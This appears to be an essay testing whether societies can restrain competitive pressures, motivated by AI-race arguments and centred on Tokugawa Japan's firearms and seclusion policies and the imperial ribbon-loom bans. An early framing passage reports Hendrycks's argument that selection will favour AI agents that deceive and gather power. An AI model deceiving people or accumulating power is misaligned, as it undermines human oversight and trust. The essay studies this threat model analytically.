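# Historical evidence that societies can bind themselves against competitive selection pressures

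## The argument that competition decides, and how history can test it

In competitive selection, actors who adopt an advantageous practice grow at the expense of those who do not, or the others copy them. It works on firms and states as well as on organisms. Societies sometimes resist it by deciding, alone or in groups, to forgo or limit a practice that would make them richer or stronger. Such a decision is a restraint. Governments have placed restraints on guns, ribbon looms, slave trading, poisonous match heads, child labour, germ weapons, refrigerants and low corporate taxes, with very different results.

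Interest in the subject has grown because of artificial intelligence. Several writers argue that competition between firms and between states will push everyone into adopting AI systems that are unsafe or that erode what people value, regardless of what anyone wants. Their forecast depends on the wider claim that nobody can for long hold back a practice that gives its users a competitive advantage. That claim applies to the past too, so historical evidence can count against it. How strongly it does so depends on how precisely the claim is stated, because loose versions are compatible with any evidence.

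### Why competition might decide

The best-known popular statement is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god in an Allen Ginsberg poem who devours what people love. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), condenses the essay's fourteen examples. In one, rats multiply until they reach the limit of their island's food. After that, any rat that spends time on something other than eating and breeding leaves fewer descendants, until only rats that do nothing else remain. In another, a factory owner in a highly competitive industry might want to pay a living wage, but a rival who pays less would undersell him. In each example, somebody finds a way to gain a competitive edge by giving up something of value. Those who do so prosper, the rest follow or disappear, and everyone ends up roughly where they started, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander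 allows that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers all slow this process, but he trusts only coordination to prevent it in the long run.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in February 2025, offers a historical mechanism for the argument. He developed it in his doctoral research and a 2015 paper, in response to a dispute among scholars of technology. An older generation had described technology as an autonomous force. Their successors studied how particular inventions came about, found people with ideas and interests making decisions, and concluded that no such force existed. Dafoe thinks the answer depends on the scale. A community can choose its tools freely for a while, but its way of living needs resources and has to survive its neighbours, and over centuries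 those two requirements determine which choices last. He responds to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition "forces us through". One of his examples comes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local self-government, until the extra cost became too high, and then it built a national grid.

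In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that corporations and armies under pressure will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive and gather power, because selection acts on anything that competes and varies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his paper, takes the formal conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass their characteristics on, and the variants spread at different rates. Business methods and military doctrines clearly meet these conditions. But the conditions are weak. They establish that selection happens, but not how strong it is or how long it takes, which is mainly what we need to know to judge whether societies can restrain it. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as fixed, and proposes constraining AI agents and building institutions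 that encourage cooperation.

The strongest version of the claim comes from Mechanize, a company that plans to automate the whole economy. Its 2025 defence of that plan, *The future of AI is already written*, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Mechanize considers two obvious counterexamples, the worldwide halt to human cloning and the near end of nuclear power in the United States, and answers that people control much less than they suppose. Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this total determinism and holds that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit points out that the stream metaphor treats today's poor coordination as permanent, although coordination has been increasing.

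A simpler problem with "only delay" is that it specifies no length of time. Without one, even a ban that held for a thousand years would count as a delay, so no restraint, however durable, could be evidence against the claim.

### Agriculture, and three ways out

The most careful version of this argument is in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper he wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". Whether a future qualifies depends on what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. People living in it may still like it, since competition can change preferences too. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi calls the bad case value erosion, the lasting loss of what people care about because actors who give it up outcompete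 those who keep it. Markets and elections that people set up deliberately do not count as evolutionary in his sense, however fierce the competition in them is.

His historical example is farming. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and carried more disease, and Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody decided to make the switch.

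Assadi calls the competitive reading of the archaeology only plausible. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, he grants that early farmers left no memoirs and that farming may even have been the better life. A larger limitation is that no one tried to stop the spread of farming, and Stone Age bands had no means of agreeing across a continent to remain foragers. The example therefore shows what competition does where restraint is absent, but not how a restraint would have fared. Testing that requires cases where people saw an advantage, tried to forgo it and left records of what followed.

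Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban an advantageous practice everywhere, because it would have a monopoly on legitimate force and no rivals. It might arise by consent or by conquest. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would also have to last, since competition would resume among its successors once it broke up. Present international bodies are far weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be seeking a bomb, which gives it real but weak influence over them.

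Strong multilateral coordination would also restrain competition, without a ruler. Assadi's model, which he takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. They watched one another and needed no outside police. This is harder for states, for two reasons. First, they hide their strength and intentions because revealing them can give away an advantage, and parties who disagree about who is stronger struggle to reach a bargain. Second, no higher court can hold them to their word.

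The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. If defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it, a society could keep an inefficient way of life without losing its land. But this would protect it only from armies, so to ignore its competitors, a society that lives by trade would also have to do without the markets in which it was losing.

Assadi uses the three conditions to estimate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that, times the chance that the third fails given both. He recommends no numbers, but even odds at each step would make this minimum one in eight. To push it below 1 percent, a person would have to give each condition about a 78 percent chance of being met, which requires a lot of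 confidence in world government or its substitutes. The historical record bears mostly on the second factor, since it contains many attempts at coordination but no world government.

### Imperfect competition, and the fear of it

Mowshowitz replies that Alexander's argument proves too much. In *Perfect Competition* he grants that perfect competition would destroy everything that doesn't help competitors win. Economists' perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full knowledge, free entry and exit, and no cost of moving anything anywhere. But the world still contains a great deal that people value, so real competition must be imperfect. *Moloch Hasn't Won* applies this reasoning to Alexander's fourteen examples one at a time. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike. Military budgets mostly settle at a bearable share of the economy, and the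 United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Mowshowitz also thinks the pressure limits itself, because an order in which nobody has the resources to raise children, maintain roads or defend norms collapses before competition can destroy everything else people value.

This is a strong reply to the idea that everything must become terrible soon. It is a weaker reply to Assadi, who agrees that modern societies have slack but offers reasons to expect it to run out. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but they may not stay there if growth slows while populations keep rising. Technology also changes too fast for any practice to become universal before the next invention alters what is advantageous. If invention slowed, selection would have that time. Mowshowitz similarly concedes that a static and technologically advanced future would be a different problem. A restraint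 that held during the last two centuries therefore held in easy conditions, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence that restraints can hold in the future.

A second point in *Perfect Competition* matters more for interpreting history. Mowshowitz holds that the expectation of perfect competition often causes the damage where competition itself is still loose. The word "competition" therefore covers two different processes, competition itself and the expectation of it.

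In selection proper, those who do not adopt a practice lose customers, territory or people, and the practice spreads even if no one understands why it works. In anticipation, actors adopt it because they fear such losses, and may do so long before any rival has taken anything from them. Dafoe made the same distinction to 80,000 Hours, observing that wars are rare in any given decade and that much of their influence comes through people who have internalized the threat. He compared this to a wind tunnel, which lets aircraft designers test a model against a copy of the outside world instead of building one wing after another and waiting for crashes.

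Anticipating a competitive loss usually changes behaviour much faster than suffering one. But people can fear an advantage that does not exist, and reassurance can change their minds. A government that adopts a weapon only because it expects its neighbour to do so may stop if it can see that the neighbour has not. Reassurance does not help a firm that is already losing customers. Anyone who argues that competition will force a practice on everyone should therefore specify which process they mean, and most do not.

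### How fast selection works

Selection proper has a speed, and a short formula gives it. Let adopters grow faster than non-adopters by *a* per year. After *t* years the ratio of adopters to non-adopters has multiplied by

e^(*at*)

If adopters begin with 1 percent of the total, their ratio to non-adopters is 1 to 99. They reach half when the ratio is 1 to 1, so it has to grow 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6 divided by *a* years, which is about 460 years with an advantage of 1 percent a year and 46 years with 10 percent. After a century of a 1 percent advantage, the adopters would still hold less than 3 percent of the total.

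These times are longer than claims of inevitability imply. However, *a* in the formula is the difference in growth between whole actors, so an advantage in one trade may barely change it. A workshop whose new machine halves its costs can drive its neighbours out of business in a few years while the country around it grows no faster than before. A practice that is irresistible among firms can therefore be almost irrelevant to competition among states. A one-time gain that does not compound, such as a single saving of 1 percent of national output, raises output once but adds nothing to *a* in later years.

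War replaces the smooth curve with sudden change. A society may fall behind for two hundred years without visible harm, then suffer all the consequences in one season when a stronger power arrives on its coast. Copying also speeds the spread of a practice, because a rival who imitates it does not have to be outgrown first. The formula therefore describes selection at its slowest, through differences in growth alone, and a practice that spread in much less time than 4.6/*a* must have had help from conquest, imitation or fear.

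### When a party keeps its word

The growth formula covers what happens to those who hold back. Whether they go on holding back is a matter of incentives. Defection means taking up the restrained practice, openly or in secret, while others still forgo it. Let *g* be what a party gains by defecting, *p* the chance that the others catch it, *s* the penalty if they do, and *r* the benefit it loses if the others then defect as well. A party that weighs only these things will stay bound as long as

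*g* ≤ *p·s* + *r*

Suppose *g* is 10, *s* is 12 and *r* is 5, in any common unit of value, and *p* is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 6 + 5 = 11, which exceeds 10, so the restraint holds. If worse detection lowers *p* to 0.25, the right-hand side drops to 3 + 5 = 8 and the restraint fails, even though the gain from the practice and the penalty have not changed. The tipping point is a detection chance of about 42 percent. At 25 percent, the parties would have to raise the penalty from 12 to 20 just to get back to the tipping point.

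Beliefs about the other parties matter as much as inspection. A party convinced that everyone else is about to defect has no *r* to lose by defecting. In the first example, the right-hand side for such a party falls from 11 to 6, and it defects at once, even with a detection probability of one half. This is how anticipation works inside an agreement, where expecting a collapse is enough to cause it.

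The formula also slightly understates the appeal of secret cheating, because it counts *r* as a certain loss, although others can retaliate only against a defection they know about. If a party can hide a practice, *r* should be multiplied by *p*, as the penalty is, and the condition becomes *g* ≤ *p*(*s* + *r*). With the first set of numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 17 = 8.5, which is less than *g*, so the restraint that seemed to hold does not.

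Most treaty tools act on one of these variables. Verification, meaning checks by inspection, measurement or reporting on whether parties keep a restraint, raises *p*. A trade measure, meaning a ban, tax or condition on imports, lowers *g* by denying outsiders the gain from undercutting those who are bound. A side payment is money, technology or another concession that the parties offer to persuade a reluctant actor to join. If they can cut it off later, its loss adds to *s*. The formula does not cover two problems, because they involve actors who never promised anything. A free rider enjoys the benefits of others' restraint without sharing the burden. Leakage is the movement of a restrained activity to places or actors that the restraint does not cover, as when a factory closes on one side of a border and opens on the other.

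### Five tests for a historical case

One clear counterexample would refute the literal claim that no restraint can last. Testing the milder claim that restraints usually fail would require a representative sample of attempts, and the famous cases are not one. A ban's longevity alone proves little about either claim. Whether the ban is a counterexample depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Was the advantage real? A society that gives up a useless practice has resisted nothing. The best evidence is what happened to competitors who kept the practice: their prices, their output, their victories. The objection that only cheap restraints survive starts from this question.

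2. Did the actors know of it? Ignorance is not restraint. If rulers never grasped what a device could do, its absence from their country reveals nothing about their power to refuse it. The reverse also happens. Actors who wrongly believed in an advantage and still held back were resisting anticipation, even though selection proper had no grip on them.

3. Was the practice really forgone? Statutes and treaties record intentions. Smuggling, secret programmes and exemptions have to come off the total, and the best witnesses are often those with no reason to flatter the ban, such as customs officers, inspectors and defectors.

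4. Did the restraint cross borders? Inside one country a government can simply forbid a thing and send the police, which makes a domestic ban a small-scale version of Assadi's world government. The hard case is restraint among actors with no common ruler. A purely national ban still carries some information if the country's firms had to compete with foreigners who were free to carry on.

5. How long did it last? Fifty years means little against an advantage of 1 percent a year, which in that time would lift adopters from 1 percent of the total to less than 2. Against an advantage of 10 percent it means a good deal, because adopters should by then have passed half. A restraint still in force has only a minimum length so far. The manner of ending matters too. Some restraints gave way to rivals who had kept the practice, as the claim predicts, while others lapsed because a cheaper substitute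 had left nothing to restrain, and those do not count as victories for competition over choice.

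## Firearms and foreign contact in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known supposed example of a society giving up a superior weapon comes from Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, governed the country from Edo (now Tokyo) between 1603 and 1867, while an emperor reigned without power. Lords under them ran their own domains and had their own samurai, the hereditary warriors. *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, describes how Japan mastered firearms and then went back to the sword.

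### Perrin's story

In 1543 Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, muskets fired by a burning cord, to the island of Tanegashima. According to *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), which retells Perrin's book, a Japanese noble bought two of them, and smiths were soon making excellent copies because the country was at civil war. On Perrin's account, the warlord Oda Nobunaga won the battle of Nagashino in 1575 with 10,000 gunners. The samurai, however, resented a weapon with which a farmer could kill the best swordsman. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the dynasty, took control of gunmaking, ordered fewer and fewer guns, and paid the smiths even when they made none. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that in Perrin's telling guns disappeared without an official ban.

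Perrin's book appealed to readers largely because many were worried about nuclear war when it appeared. *Giving Up the Bomb*, a review in the magazine RAIN, paired it with a volume on nuclear dangers. Perrin granted that the analogy was inexact, but he concluded that progress is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". If he had the facts right, Japan would be a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody can hold back an advantageous practice, because rival lords with private armies would have given up a weapon that had won their battles and done without it for more than two centuries.

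### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have rejected this story since the 1980s because local records contradict it. Tamara Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) brings their findings together in English. In 1634 the lord of Kumamoto, in the south, surveyed some major parts of his domain and found 1,630 firearms in villagers' hands. In 1641 he found 2,173. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745, almost one for every two, and 586 in 1836. Villagers often had more guns than the warriors who ruled them. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had over 1,000 and warriors had 200.

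Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, explains that for most of the period villagers thought of guns as farm tools for frightening or killing the animals that ate their crops. One estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any time, but Howell thinks the true number may have been far higher, because the estimate is based on the number of samurai. Perrin's evidence for the opposing view includes an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders hardly knew what a gun was. The domains' own registers are much stronger evidence than a visitor's impression of a single island.

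In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took over, ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. This decree gives less support for Perrin than it first seems to. Its second article mentioned only swords, and officials used the decree mainly to mark rank, by reserving for samurai the right to wear a long and a short sword. Enomoto cites other orders from the same years that let villagers keep guns for use against animals.

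Officials did control these guns, sometimes harshly. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that they inspected 1,040 guns in Matsumoto and confiscated 500. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, and the village decided who could use it. Enomoto found one village that refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish.

Samurai kept their guns as well. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012) describes guns at weddings, funerals and New Year ceremonies, and on a painted screen of a 1642 procession with ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. Gunnery became one of the recognized martial arts. Galindo García counts 72 scrolls about it from eight schools between 1608 and 1621 alone, which suggests that the warrior class did not despise the weapon.

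Tokugawa Japan kept its guns, contrary to the claim that it gave them up, but people largely stopped shooting one another. Both sides used firearms heavily in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38 (Keith 2008), and a very long peace followed. The shogunate had already threatened in 1610 to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. By the mid-eighteenth century it generally forbade lords to fire on protesting villagers unless the villagers fired first. Protesters brought guns and used them for signalling. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to use firearms against each other. Lords kept it largely because they feared that villagers would no longer see them as legitimate if they broke it. This restraint lasted for generations, but a common ruler could punish anyone who broke it.

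### Why the guns stopped improving

A narrower version of Perrin's thesis is easier to defend. Matchlocks were still Japan's dominant firearm in the 1850s, long after European armies had replaced them with flintlocks, which make their own spark. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, so ignorance does not explain why they kept the matchlock. Samurai Archives reports that smiths occasionally made flintlocks and suggests that shooters may have preferred the matchlock's gentler recoil.

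Alexander Astroth argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns. A 2021 blog post, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, contrasts his view with those of the historians Peter Lorge, who argues that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who writes that guns "went out of style because war ended".

Strict rules on gunsmiths support Astroth's argument. From 1607 the gunsmiths of Nagahama, one of the main centres of the trade, needed approval from Edo for their orders. The shogunate warned them against travelling to other provinces or sharing their methods, and later paid them a stipend so that they would not look for other customers.

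Peace is at best half the explanation for the decline in gun production. If it had simply removed the demand, output should have dropped soon after 1615, when the siege of Osaka ended the civil wars. Instead, output at Sakai, the other main centre, rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 3,883 in 1653. Galindo García dates the steepest falls to two later periods, one after new restrictions around Edo in 1657 and the other after those policies were extended to the whole country from the 1680s. By about 1700 Sakai was making five hundred guns a year or fewer. Demand also continued despite the restrictions. Villagers who could not get a licensed gun bought hidden ones, and some lords evaded the controls too. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, transport and tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade from the Nagahama smiths, then set up a gun works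 that ran until the nineteenth century.

Perrin's production figures are much weaker evidence. He reports that in 1673 the shogunate had a standing order at Nagahama for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García gives the same two numbers as the town's total output from 1625 to 1673. Whichever reading is correct, the figures cover only one town's authorized production.

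Astroth is therefore largely right about manufacture, but his claim about improvement is harder to accept. The known rules governed who could make, order and own guns, and none appears to have banned better designs. The Nagahama smiths kept making barrels lighter and added screws to their locks. But a smith who lived on a stipend and needed permission to sell had little reason to invent anything, and a matchlock was good enough for scaring boar. Stagnation looks more like a by-product of keeping the lords weak than a goal of the shogunate. Lauro blames the decline on peace, the restrictions and isolation together. Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, since the shogunate kept the peace partly by controlling weapons.

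### Closing the country

The shogunate's limits on foreign contact were a much clearer case of restraint, because it deliberately gave up something valuable and said so in writing. In the first decade of the seventeenth century it began to restrict the building of ocean-going ships. It then confined European traders to one or two ports, expelled the Spanish in 1624, and from 1635 forbade its subjects to travel abroad. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and in 1641 it moved the Dutch, the only Europeans left, to Dejima, an artificial islet in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants could trade at Nagasaki under similar confinement, and some trade continued with Korea, the Ryukyu islands and the Ainu. Some foreign goods and ideas still came in through channels that the shogunate could watch.

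The lords had the most to gain from defecting, particularly those in the west, who had grown rich on trade with the Asian mainland and had fought against Ieyasu. To control them, the shogunate established a system called alternate attendance in 1635, which required lords to spend every other year in Edo and their wives and heirs to live there permanently as hostages. Keeping two households and marching a retinue back and forth used up money that could have paid for an army. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns going into Edo and for noblewomen trying to leave it. Loyal lords held the neighbouring domains and could report on the others.

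Compliance was incomplete. The shogunate often let lords quietly neglect its orders as long as they submitted in public and avoided open disorder, and in 1675 it had to repeat a rule on gun licences that it had issued in 1661. Still, no lord openly broke with the policy for about two hundred years.

None of these controls could stop a foreign navy, so Japan also relied on its distance from other powers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Allan Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, remarked that Japan could fall so far behind only because the sea made it hard to invade, and that a country on the Asian steppe could never have done so. The sea barrier is a defensive advantage in Assadi's sense. Foreigners also had little reason to force their way in. The English East India Company had left voluntarily in 1623 because its business in Japan was unprofitable.

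Keeping its old guns also put Japan at only a moderate disadvantage for most of its two centuries of restraint. European infantry mostly carried smoothbores until the middle of the nineteenth century. Their flintlocks were handier than matchlocks, but the large advantage in range came only with the rifle, at about the time when steamships made Japan much easier to reach. The Tokyo historian Toru Hoya reproduces the results of a nineteenth-century shooting trial in which twenty men fired ten shots each, at several distances, at a target 6 feet high and 20 feet wide. At 100 yards they hit it 74.5 percent of the time with smoothbore muskets and 94.5 percent with the new Minié rifle. At 400 yards the figures were 4.5 and 52.5 percent. Japan's restraint collapsed within about fifteen years of facing this much larger advantage.

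### Perry and the rush to rearm

Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese reformers before the Americans arrived. The reformers responded by introducing Western gunnery and warning about the state of the coastal defences. This is a clear case of anticipation, because they had seen from China's experience what might happen to Japan.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into Edo Bay with steam warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the following year. By 1855 it was planning to manufacture 10,000 Western-style guns, and in 1861 gunnery teachers made 8,000 under contract. That same year the shogunate planned to copy 2,000 American rifles. Some of these weapons were outdated almost as soon as workshops had learned to make them, because the technology was changing so fast. Hoya notes that Japanese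 makers could not match the newest Western cannon or produce breech-loading rifles, which had to be imported.

The western domain of Satsuma held a contest in 1865 to settle which guns were better. A matchlock master and his chief disciples fired repeatedly at a metal plate 200 yards away. They mostly missed, and their hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader then drove his bullets halfway into the metal. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, many of them British Enfield rifles from foreign merchants.

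These imports revived the competition among domains that the shogunate had spent two centuries suppressing. The shogunate was too poor to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords rearm themselves, including those it trusted least. Satsuma and its ally Chōshū built rifle armies and overthrew the shogunate in the war of 1868–69. In 1873 the new government introduced conscription, which left the samurai without a distinct military role.

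Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the Japanese did choose their own path on firearms and industry, but that their choice was "time limited" by how long the West would leave them alone. The steamship and the cannon plainly caused the change in Japan, but in most societies, he added, people copy powerful neighbours out of admiration or absorb outside pressure so gradually that it is hard to say what caused a change.

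Dafoe is right about how Japan's restraint ended. The growth formula also suggests why such a choice would have a time limit: a rival that gained only 1 percent a year on Japan between 1639 and 1854 would have become more than eight times stronger relative to it, while the sea that protected Japan grew no wider. But the corrections to Perrin weaken Dafoe's example where it concerns guns, which the Japanese never gave up. The example still holds for the policy on foreign contact and the slow decline in military technology that accompanied it. That restraint was deliberate and lasted more than two hundred years, and the shogunate knew roughly what it was missing. It ended as believers in competition would predict, under pressure from an outsider that had kept developing what Japan had forgone.

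The restraint also involved only one government, ruling one group of islands. No foreign power had agreed to any restraint, so we cannot learn from this case how long an agreement among rivals would last. Japan also survived falling behind. It had to accept unwanted treaties, and the Tokugawa lost power, but the country remained independent and became a major military power within a few decades. It could recover because merchants sold it the rifles it lacked and its rivals had not used their lead to conquer it.

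## The ban on the ribbon loom in the Holy Roman Empire

While Japan's shoguns had to bind only their own subjects, craftsmen in central Europe in the same period tried to keep a machine out of several hundred territories at once. The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of principalities and self-governing cities, covering most of today's Germany and Austria, under an elected emperor with little power over their internal affairs. In 1685 and again in 1719, an emperor banned ribbons woven on a new kind of loom. Eighty years after the first edict, weavers were using the loom openly in Prussia, in Saxony and on the outskirts of Vienna.

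### One weaver, sixteen ribbons

An ordinary hand loom made one ribbon at a time. The new machine, which Germans called a ribbon mill and the English an engine loom, wove many side by side. A weaver stood in front and drove the whole mechanism with a lever. By the 1660s one person could make up to sixteen ribbons at once, according to Burghartz in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel's economy between 1670 and 1810. Silk ribbon was in high demand because baroque fashion used it for garters, hems, fastenings and furniture.

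The loom raised each weaver's output at most sixteenfold, and the price of ribbon fell by less because silk and the loom itself were expensive. Before weaving could begin, women also had to sort, double and twist the thread, and a dyer had to colour it, and the new machine did not speed up any of this work. Still, in 1749 the Prussian government described imported mill-made ribbons as incomparably cheaper than those made by its own weavers.

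Those weavers belonged to craft guilds. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, defines a craft guild as a local association of the independent practitioners of one trade. All craft guilds sought an exclusive right from the authorities to practise their trade. Masters trained apprentices and employed journeymen, qualified workers who often travelled from town to town. The ribbon mill lowered the price of what the masters sold. It also suited businesses in which a merchant bought the looms and the silk and paid country people to weave at home, outside the guild's control.

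### What the emperors banned

Later writers have often copied their list of bans on the ribbon loom from a page of Karl Marx's *Capital*, which Bibliomania reproduces. The list begins in Danzig, where the mayor supposedly had the inventor strangled or drowned for fear that the machine would put people out of work. Leiden banned the loom after ribbon weavers rioted. The Dutch States General restricted it in the 1630s and permitted it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and Hamburg's senate ordered it burned in public. Marx writes that an imperial edict of 19 February 1685 banned its use throughout Germany. Charles VI renewed the edict on 9 February 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

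The story of the Danzig murder deserves little trust. Marx took it from an Italian abbot, who was repeating what another man said he had seen fifty years earlier. By Marx's dating of the abbot's text, the loom would have been in Danzig around 1529, a century before it reached Leiden. Marx also slightly misdates the English disturbances, placing them in 1676. A history quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution* dates the London riots to August 1675, when weavers destroyed at least 85 engine looms belonging to 24 owners.

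He gives the right years for the imperial edicts but probably misdescribes what they prohibited. Burghartz describes the 1685 decree as a ban on selling goods made on the looms, and the 1719 decree as the renewal of a ban on importing those goods. The specialist study of the loom is Pfister's "Craft guilds and technological change" (2008), a chapter in S. R. Epstein and Maarten Prak's collection *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800*. The book's index has entries for the bans of 1685 and 1719 and for a ban on engine-loom products. The edicts may also have forbidden the machine, but the ban on its products was what frightened people outside the Empire.

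The difference matters because a ban on using a machine does not apply abroad. A ban on its products can also keep out imports, and governments later used this kind of trade measure successfully against poisonous matches. If the ban on the loom's products had worked, foreign weavers would have gained nothing in Germany by owning the loom.

The ban was hard to enforce. The Empire grouped its territories into regions called circles, which were supposed to help carry out imperial law. In its commentary on a 1731 imperial law on guilds, German History in Documents and Images' *Reichshandwerksordnung* points out that the circles had no means of enforcement. The task fell to individual princes and city councils, not all of whom objected to cheap ribbon. The ribbon-makers apparently had to keep lobbying after winning the ban. A file from the Swabian Circle, Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg's *Handwerkssachen*,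 contains a pamphlet about mill looms that an Augsburg printer produced for the craft in 1720, the year after the second edict.

The guilds did have one sanction of their own that crossed borders. A journeyman who had worked on a ribbon mill risked his good name in the craft, and with it his chance of finding work in the next town. This custom seems to have had some force, since Prussia later took trouble to abolish it.

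### Basel goes its own way

Basel belonged to the Swiss Confederation, which had been legally independent of the Empire since 1648, but its merchants depended on German fairs. In 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann came home from a long stay with relatives in Amsterdam, bringing a loom he had smuggled out of Haarlem. The Dutch restricted the machine at home and prohibited its export. The Basel Historical Museum dates the breakthrough to around 1670, when local weavers had reconstructed the loom, and by then 22 were running.

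In that year Basel's guild weavers asked the council to keep the machine out. They feared competition from the merchants, and they feared that the Empire, where mill-made ribbon had a reputation as botched work, would shut out Basel's goods. The threat of a ban was therefore already influencing people fifteen years before the first edict. The merchants offered a new export tax on the looms' output, which helped win over the council. Topkaya, Hochreiter and Heiniger's *Produzieren und Finanzieren* describes the outcome as a compromise in which the council banned the loom inside the city walls and allowed it in the countryside. If so, the merchants gave up little, because country labour was cheaper and free of guild rules.

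By 1690 Basel had 222 looms, after growth of about 12 percent a year, and in the 1680s the city became the Empire's leading supplier of silk ribbon. The first edict came during this expansion, so its early effect cannot have been large. Trade hardly grew in the first two decades of the eighteenth century. The ban may have contributed, although much of Europe was at war for most of those years.

The second edict, obtained by Augsburg's ribbon-makers, alarmed Basel. The city's merchant directorate, an early chamber of commerce, warned that several thousand people in Basel and its villages would starve, as would the poor of the Zurich, Bern and Lucerne countryside, who spun yarn for Basel. The directorate had reason to exaggerate, but the city was worried enough to take its case to the imperial court in Vienna, with little success. Burghartz reports that Basel then reached a comparatively cheap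 settlement in Frankfurt, which secured its merchants' access to the fair there. Exports rose quickly from the 1740s, and by 1786 Basel had 2,206 looms.

### Prussia follows

Once Basel was ahead, it tried to stop others from catching up. In 1722 the council banned the export of ribbon looms from its countryside but let city manufacturers take them to their own branches abroad. In 1737 it forbade workers in the manufactories to enter foreign service, and later offered rewards to informers.

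Weavers took their knowledge abroad anyway. Hans Peter Thommen had made ribbons in a village near Basel until the council reserved that business for citizens of the town. In 1731 a Prussian inspector recruited him, and he took a group of weavers to Potsdam, but they had little success. Marx von Känel, also from the country, escaped from prison in the Basel countryside. In 1762 Maria Theresa, whose father had renewed the ban as emperor and whose husband was now emperor, granted him a privilege for a "Swiss ribbon factory" outside Vienna. His firm almost went bankrupt in 1769, largely because Basel's ribbons were still cheaper. His weavers came from the same villages as Basel's, so Basel's lead by then must have come from more than the loom, probably from low rural wages and good trading connections.

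Prussia changed its law between these two episodes, in an edict that Frederick II issued in Berlin on 18 July 1749. In the preamble, he was unusually frank about the guilds' losses to foreign competitors. The ribbon-makers' guilds had held the exclusive right to weave ribbons on their looms since 1735. The work was slow and needed so many people that their upkeep consumed the profit. Swiss and Dutch ribbons from the mills were so much cheaper that the guild masters could not hold their own market. Frederick called it a harmful abuse to refuse a means of keeping necessary goods cheap merely because the regulations of foreign states treated that means as contrary to guild custom.

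Frederick then issued a fairly limited order. It allowed guild masters in all his lands, inside and outside the Empire, to set up ribbon mills beside their ordinary looms and work them openly with journeymen and apprentices, but it did not require them to. Anyone who treated these workers as dishonourable faced punishment, and no master could turn away a travelling journeyman merely for refusing to use the machine. Frederick did not abolish the guilds or open the trade to outsiders. He also did not mention the emperors' bans, although many of his lands lay within the Empire.

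### Why the ban failed

Everyone knew that Basel used ribbon mills, so the condition for staying bound failed there because of the penalty, not detection. The panic of 1719 suggests that losing the German market would have hurt Basel enough to outweigh the gain from the loom. But the loom was ruining weavers in places like Augsburg, while the most important fair was in Frankfurt, which depended on visiting merchants. Frankfurt had little reason to impose a penalty on Augsburg's behalf, and Basel bought its way out.

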